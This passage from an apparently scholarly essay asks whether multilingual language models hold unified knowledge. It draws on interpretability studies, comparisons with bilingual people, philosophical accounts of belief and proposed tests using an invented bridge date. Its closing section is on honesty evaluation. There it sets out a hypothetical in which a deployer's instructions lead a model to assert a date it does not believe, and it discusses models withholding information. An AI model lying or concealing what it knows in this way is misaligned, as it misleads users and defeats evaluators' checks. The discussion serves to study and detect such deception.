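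When the model correctly answered a question in Japanese, the English answer typically became the top candidate around layer 21, and the Japanese answer replaced it only in the last few layers. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model finds the fact through a process centred on English and then translates it. The middle layers may instead represent a concept that isn't specific to any language but is closest to the English word because most of the training text was English. Under both explanations, the languages share part of the computation.

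The model got only 21.3 per cent of the answers right, and Lu and colleagues found two points at which it failed:

- In 21.7 per cent of the errors, the right English answer formed in the middle layers, but the model gave a wrong answer in the language of the question.
- In the other 78.3 per cent, the right English answer never became the top candidate.

In the first case, the model had found the right answer in English but failed to translate it. When the researchers asked it to translate the English answers, it got 56 per cent of them right. They then calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between translating a word and recalling a fact, and added this difference to its activity while it answered factual questions. When the model had formed the right English answer, this raised the share of right final answers from 40 to 68 per cent. The model could evidently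 translate many of the words it had failed to translate when first answering the questions.

The second case is harder to interpret, because a model that fails to recall a fact when asked in Japanese may lack the fact or merely be unable to access it. Lu and colleagues found that the early steps of recall were weaker for questions in languages other than English. In English, the relation (for example "religion" in a question about Thailand's main religion) became the top candidate at layer 16 in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent in the other languages. Showing the model five examples in the same language brought these steps closer to those for English questions. The researchers also derived a signal from such examples and added it to the model's activity. Together, their two interventions raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, so the model must have stored at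 least some of the facts it had failed to recall. However, the model was small and got about four in five questions wrong, so it may not represent larger ones, and these percentages could be quite different in GPT-5.5.

Training can also change how much a model's languages share representations. von Rad and colleagues tried several ways of training models on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. One method rewarded a model for its answers across languages together. In an already multilingual model, this method carried over best to questions with free-form answers and to languages left out of training. The model also became less specialised by language internally, which fits the idea that its languages had come to share more of their representations. However, the method that made answers most consistent during testing did not carry over to free-form answers, so training a model to answer one kind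 of question consistently across languages doesn't necessarily make the same facts easier to recall for another kind.

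## The argument from bilingual people to language models

Aggarwal and colleagues take language-dependent answers as a sign that models often memorise facts language by language and fail to carry them across. Hardly anyone would conclude this about a bilingual woman who names different lakes in Mandarin and English. If she has unified knowledge despite her answers, perhaps a model can too. The argument runs as follows:

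1. Bilingual people give language-dependent answers.
2. We are right to credit them with unified knowledge all the same.
3. Models' language-dependent answers are similar to theirs in the respects that matter.
4. So such answers do not, by themselves, defeat the claim that a model has unified knowledge.

This version of the argument combines research on people with research on models. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) also begin with bilingual people in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*. They cite brain studies in which bilingual people draw on largely shared meanings for both languages but process each language's word forms separately. They ask how models organise facts in their weights, whereas the argument above is about what we may credit a model with knowing.

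Two respects matter, judging by the abilities that make a bilingual person a single knower. She must be able to use the information behind her answer in one language when she is speaking the other, and she must be able to resolve a conflict between her two answers when she considers them together.

### What the human cases can excuse

Most of the variation in people's answers is either harmless or a failure to answer. The Mandarin speakers changed which lakes they named. When balanced bilinguals could not recall invented facts after a change of language, they mostly left the questions unanswered. A model that places Dijon in Brazil when asked in Hindi makes a kind of error that these people rarely made. Their example can excuse a model that lists different lakes in different languages, but it's much less clear that it can excuse one that places the same city in different countries.

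The best reply is that chat models may be more willing to guess than people are. Researchers could remove this difference by forbidding people to answer "I don't know" in an experiment, or by rewarding models for that answer. If people's wrong answers then rose by as much as their blanks had before, models would differ from people in their habit of answering and not in memory. Until someone runs that experiment, the human evidence supports the argument well for open questions, fairly well for facts that are not recalled in one language, and poorly for confident contradictions.

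The comparison would largely survive even if bilingual people didn't have unified knowledge. A defender of fragmentation could say that the woman with two answers about the planets has two bodies of belief, and that we should correct our view of people. But if fragmented people still know things, as Lewis tentatively suggested, fragmentation wouldn't stop a model from knowing things either. We could then conclude only that language-dependent answers are no worse a sign in models than in people.

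More worryingly, no experiment has tested whether bilingual people repair conflicts between their languages. We credit them with unified knowledge mainly because we live and work with them and see them translate what they remember, correct themselves, and act in one language on news they heard in the other. We have so much of this experience that it would be odd to distrust it because psychologists haven't repeated it in a laboratory. But it is all experience of people, so we can't use it to judge how a model behaves.

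### Where models differ from people

A person who recalls Qinghai Lake more easily in Mandarin learned about it on some occasion, and her memory includes a trace of the language used then. A language model has no such occasions, so one could argue that its answers vary between languages for an entirely different reason.

But people also forget the occasion on which they learned a fact. Few adults can say when they learned the capital of Sichuan, and bilinguals reportedly often forget which language they learned a fact in. They still recall the fact more easily in one language, and training might leave a model in much the same condition. Romanou and colleagues found that some models answered the same questions about a region better in English and others did better in the local language, and they suggest that differences in training text may explain this. Two bilingual people who went to different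 schools might differ in the same way.

The language of a question also takes effect in a somewhat similar way in people and models. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) traced the flow of information through models in ten languages. In models that generate text one token at a time, as chatbots do, information about what the question asks for (say, a capital city) reaches the point where the answer forms before information about the language does. The model extracts an answer only after both have arrived, so the language could affect which answer it extracts as well as how it words the answer. This is roughly the order in the account of human recall that combines shared concepts with the ratio rule. The resemblance is loose, however, because the study didn't test whether the language of a question favours facts that the model learned in that language.

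The woman with two flat numbers noticed that they conflicted. Models give one answer in Bulgarian and another in English with no sign of noticing, but usually they have had no chance to notice. Researchers ask the two questions in separate conversations, and a standard model carries no memory from one to the next, so it is in the position of a woman who forgot her first interview before the second began.

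In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) distinguish between beliefs held by the model itself, by a single conversation with it, and by a persona the model has taken on. They let models reason about a case for a while, then split the conversation into several copies and compared the copies' beliefs. Beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so two conversations with the same model can arrive at different beliefs.

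*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes dispositional beliefs from occurrent ones. A dispositional belief, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, is one that a person has even while asleep. An occurrent belief is a judgement she is making right now. In a neural network, Chalmers would look for dispositional beliefs in the weights and for judgements in the activity a particular input produces. Conflicting answers from two conversations are conflicting judgements. The question that matters for unified knowledge is whether the weights also contain conflicting beliefs.

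Once the woman has corrected her flat number, she can remember the correction. But even if a model notices a conflict and settles it within a conversation, its weights do not change, so it may make the same mistake at the start of the next conversation unless the software around it has saved a note.

So the claim that models resemble people in the respects that matter may be true for one fact and false for another, even within the same model.

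### Removing an objection without giving evidence

Even if every premise is true, the argument gives no positive reason to think that a model's knowledge is unified. A little probability shows why. Suppose we start out thinking that a model is equally likely to have unified knowledge or separate bodies of information. Let u be the chance that a unified model would give different answers in two languages, and s the chance that a divided one would. Once we have seen different answers, the probability that the model is unified is

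u / (u + s)

Let s be 90 per cent. The figures are invented.

| Chance of different answers from a unified model (u) | Probability that the model is unified, after seeing them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 50% |

Someone who has never thought about bilingual people may assume the first row and treat different answers in different languages as a serious objection to the view that a model is unified. Learning that unified knowers often give different answers moves her towards the last row, but even there her probability that the model is unified only returns to the 50 per cent she began with. It would rise above that only if she thought unified models give different answers more often than divided ones do, and nobody has a reason to think that.

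Which row applies also depends on the question. For "Name four lakes", u is probably close to s, so different answers are almost no evidence either way. For a well-known fact with one correct answer, u is low even in people, so a reliable contradiction still counts against unity. The argument therefore works best for open-ended questions, where different answers were least troubling to begin with.

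The answers found in a library can also depend on the language used. Its Bulgarian and English encyclopedias may list different lakes and give different dates for the same event, but they are separate books. Language-dependent answers are therefore not enough to show that knowledge is unified. We have other reasons to think a bilingual person's knowledge is unified, but someone would have to supply such reasons for a model.

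### What philosophers require of a belief

The library might raise a more basic doubt about whether a model knows anything at all. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, point out that we can learn about the world from a dictionary, or from animal tracks in the snow, without supposing that the dictionary or the snow knows anything. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. If he is right, the model has no knowledge to unify, and the comparison with bilingual people can't help, because it assumes that both people and models can know things.

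In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) object that Shanahan infers how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. A model might likewise track which sentences are true because this helps it predict text.

Hofweber and colleagues think more is necessary. Truth is the standard of correctness for a belief, so a false belief is defective because it is false. A daydream about being head chef at a French restaurant can be false without being defective. After the first stage of training, a model's internal states serve only to predict text, and even an accurate internal picture of the world would count as a tool for that purpose. Developers then usually train the model further on human ratings of its answers.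 If those ratings reward truthfulness, the internal states can acquire truth as a standard and become beliefs. The disagreement is about whether a state is a belief because of what it does in the system or because of what it is supposed to do. This may not matter much for today's chatbots, because they have usually gone through the further training.

How we judge a contradiction in a model's output depends on how the model was trained. Norms of coherence, such as the norm against believing both a claim and its opposite, apply to people even when they break them. They don't apply to a toaster, which Hofweber and colleagues call arational rather than irrational. A model that has only learned to predict text is also arational on their view. If Bulgarian texts give one date for an event and English texts another, it does its job well by reproducing both. A model further trained to be truthful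 falls short if it does the same, because at least one of the dates must be wrong.

When a model gives inconsistent answers, the answers alone don't show whether it lacks coherence or has faithfully learned from texts that disagree. Hofweber and colleagues would distinguish these possibilities by training a model on text whose consistency researchers control. Researchers could use the same method to repeat Marian and Fausey's experiment on a model, by including invented facts that appear in only one language of the training text.

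Herrmann and Levinstein list four requirements for an internal state of a model to count as something like a belief, and all of them come in degrees:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: it is reasonably consistent, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning doesn't change it.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
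- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

Translation is a kind of rewording, so a model doesn't fully meet the coherence requirement if its internal representation of whether a claim is true changes with the language. Herrmann and Levinstein want coherence partly because it lets us understand a model as viewing the world in roughly one way, which is close to what unified knowledge means. Their fourth requirement, use, also matters because the representation could be the same in every language without affecting the model's answers.

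All four concern what happens inside the model. Researchers usually look for such states with a probe, a small separate program that learns to tell true sentences from false ones using only the numbers inside the model. If a probe classified the right date as true in both languages while the model gave a wrong one in English, the belief would be unified and the fault would lie in the output. Probes aren't yet reliable enough for such a result to be decisive. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a probe trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Its accuracy was over 80 per cent but fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added sentences with "not". If a probe fails on Bulgarian sentences, the fault may lie in the probe rather than the model.

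Chalmers is less concerned with whether models have beliefs in the full sense. He proposes "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, so that even a thermostat can represent the temperature. He replies to the objection that models are too unreliable to believe anything by noting that people also give many wrong answers. A model that always gives the same wrong answer plausibly has a false belief. If its answer depends on the prompt, it has no stable belief on that question, and he suggests treating it as a case of Schwitzgebel's in-between belief. Changing the language changes the prompt, so on this view a model that gives different dates for the same event in two languages has no definite belief about the date, though it may have definite beliefs about many other things.

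### One bridge with two dates

Suppose a small Bulgarian town opened a bridge in 1934, and a language model gives that year when asked in Bulgarian but 1943 when asked in English.

Both dates might be correct. Perhaps the town rebuilt the bridge in 1943 and the English question did not specify which opening. Different calendars can also produce two correct dates. Russia's October Revolution took place on 25 October by the calendar then in use there and on 7 November by the modern one, so a model could give one date in Russian and the other in English without contradicting itself.

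If the question is clear, the next step is to ask it many times. The table gives two invented sets of results for 100 attempts in each language.

| Answer | Bulgarian | English, scattered | English, firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 90 | 45 | 2 |
| 1943 | 2 | 15 | 93 |
| Other years | 8 | 40 | 5 |

In the scattered case, 1934 is still the most common answer in English, so the model seems to have the fact but retrieve it less reliably. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that answers vary significantly more from run to run in languages with less training text. In the firm case, the model consistently favours a wrong answer. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) predicts such a bias both when a model's knowledge is confined to one language and when the model misunderstands the question. Four further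 tests can help distinguish these two causes.

A researcher can ask the model to translate the name of the bridge in both directions. If the model confuses the bridge with another one, it resembles Pierre with his two names for London, and the two dates it gives needn't conflict. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models' consistency is closely associated with how well they match names across languages.

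If the model does recognise the name, the researcher can tell it, in English, to answer in Bulgarian first and then translate. An answer of 1934 would show that an English conversation can reach the information through Bulgarian. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, searching through several languages consistently improved the recall of every model tested. But a model with two separate stores and a translator between them would also answer 1934. And if the model goes through Bulgarian only when instructed, its success is partly due to the person who thought of the instruction, whereas the author from Moldova goes back to Romanian for the phone number without anyone's advice.

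In a new conversation, the researcher shows the model both years and asks which is right, once in each language. If it chooses 1934 both times, it can settle the conflict. If it chooses 1934 in Bulgarian and 1943 in English, its answer still depends on the language even after it has seen both years, which is the clearest sign of separate information. A model that picks at random will choose 1934 in both languages a quarter of the time (1/2 × 1/2), so the test needs many facts, and the order of the two answers should vary.

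Hofweber and colleagues offer a finer measure. They define how strongly a model believes a claim as

strength of belief = assent / (assent + dissent)

where assent is the total probability of replies such as "yes" to the question whether the claim is true, and dissent is that of replies such as "no". Suppose that for "Did the bridge open in 1934?" these are 0.81 and 0.09 in Bulgarian, which gives 0.90. In English they are 0.36 and 0.54, which gives 0.40. The model then leans towards 1943 in English without having lost 1934 entirely. If its strength of belief in 1943 is also 0.85 in English, the two English figures add up to 1.25. A consistent believer's can't add up to more than 1, since the bridge opened only once. In that case, the model is incoherent within English alone, and its two languages aren't the whole problem.

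The researcher can give the model a richer cue by adding details to the English question, such as the river and the engineer's name, but nothing that hints at the decade. If the answer changes to 1934, the fact was already available and the first question was too weak a cue. If no added detail helps, it becomes more likely that the two languages draw on separate information, although a better cue might still work. The researcher should also add similar details to questions that the model misses in both languages, which Romanou and colleagues call "knowledge-dark". If the details help just as much there, they may only be making the answers easier to guess.

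**Further inference.** The researcher asks, in English and without mentioning a year, whether people could drive across the bridge when the Second World War began in Europe. The answer is yes if the bridge opened in 1934 and no if it opened in 1943. If the model answers yes in English but gives 1943 as the date, the right information guides its reasoning and the error arises when it states the year. If it answers no, the wrong year guides its reasoning in English, which is part of what a belief does. The model could easily guess the answer to a single yes-or-no question, so this test too needs several questions about each fact.

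Inferences can also fail within one language. Chalmers describes work in which researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model then produced advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower, but it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked what tower Rome has. A failure in the English bridge test therefore means little until the researcher has measured how often the model makes such inferences when both steps are in English.

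With an open model, researchers can also change a fact in one language and see whether the change appears in others. Verma and colleagues altered the weights of Llama-3.1-8B so that it would give a new answer to an English question. The table shows how often the new answer became more probable than the old one when they used their most successful method on one set of facts.

| Language of the question | New answer more probable than the old |
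|---|---|
| English | 97% |
| German | 90% |
| Hindi | 59% |
| Chinese | 58% |
| Urdu | 54% |

If all languages drew on one stored entry, we might expect the change to reach all of them. Verma and colleagues measure how far it falls short, relative to the size of the English change, with this formula:

(shortfall)² = (γ − α)² + (r⊥ / r₁)²

Here r₁ is the size of the English change, α is the share of that change that reaches the translated question, and γ is the share needed in the other language. The size of the part of the needed change that points in a different direction is r⊥, and increasing the English change cannot supply that part. In German, α peaked at about 0.4, while in Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08. The r⊥ term was also large, so a gap would remain even if α and γ were equal.

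This is weaker evidence for separate information than it looks. Verma and colleagues stress that such methods write to a place in the model that may not be where it stores the fact. Chalmers, discussing the same family of methods, notes that altered models handle "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately, and infers that the methods don't reveal a robust representation of the concept. The opposite result would also need careful interpretation, because Verma and colleagues cite work in which models answered consistently across languages without necessarily sharing representations.

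Smolin and Wilder's method could test many facts at once. In each of three settings, including screening patients for kidney disease, they asked a model 16 questions about each of 500 cases. The model had to give a probability in some answers and a decision or a bet in others. From some of the answers they inferred a single number for each case, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80 and 95 per cent of cases in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using two numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions.

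Researchers have varied the kind of question, and they could vary the language in the same way. If a number inferred from Bulgarian answers predicted the English answers as well as one inferred from other English answers, the model would be acting on one set of beliefs. If accurate predictions required a separate number for each language, it would be acting on two sets. The result would apply only to the subjects they tested.

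### Judging honesty from an answer in one language

If the model gives 1934 in Bulgarian but 1943 in English, it isn't necessarily lying in English. To lie is to assert something contrary to what one believes, and the Bulgarian answer doesn't establish what information the model could use to answer the English question. Similarly, a witness who can't recall a detail in English but recalls it a week later in Spanish wasn't necessarily hiding it.

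A fairer check compares answers within one language. Suppose a neighbouring town claims to have the region's oldest bridge, built in 1938, and a company deploys the model with instructions to promote that town. The evaluator asks for the date in English, first without those instructions and then with them.

| Plain question in Bulgarian | Plain question in English | English, with a reason to mislead | Most likely explanation |
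|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 1943 | 1943 | An honest mistake |
| 1934 | 1934 | 1943 | Dishonesty |
| 1934 | Sometimes 1934, sometimes 1943 | 1943 | Unclear without many repetitions |

Only the two English columns are relevant to honesty. Evaluators should also ask the plain question in several forms. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test that separates honesty from accuracy, checks whether a model expresses a belief consistently across related questions. It reports that larger models pass these checks more often. An evaluator who finds a consistent belief in English still has to check for one in Bulgarian before judging the model's honesty there.

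This check fails if a model also conceals what it believes when the question is plain. The measure that Hofweber and colleagues propose wouldn't help, as they acknowledge, because it infers belief from the model's own answers. Probes might help because they read internal states directly. But a probe trained only on English sentences could flag an honest Bulgarian answer as a lie, or miss a real lie, so researchers would first have to test it on Bulgarian answers whose honesty isn't in doubt.

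The same caution applies when a model answers "I don't know" in English about something it readily explains in Bulgarian. The model may be withholding the information, or the English question may not have retrieved it. In either case, a safety evaluator who wants to know what the model can reveal has to ask in both languages.
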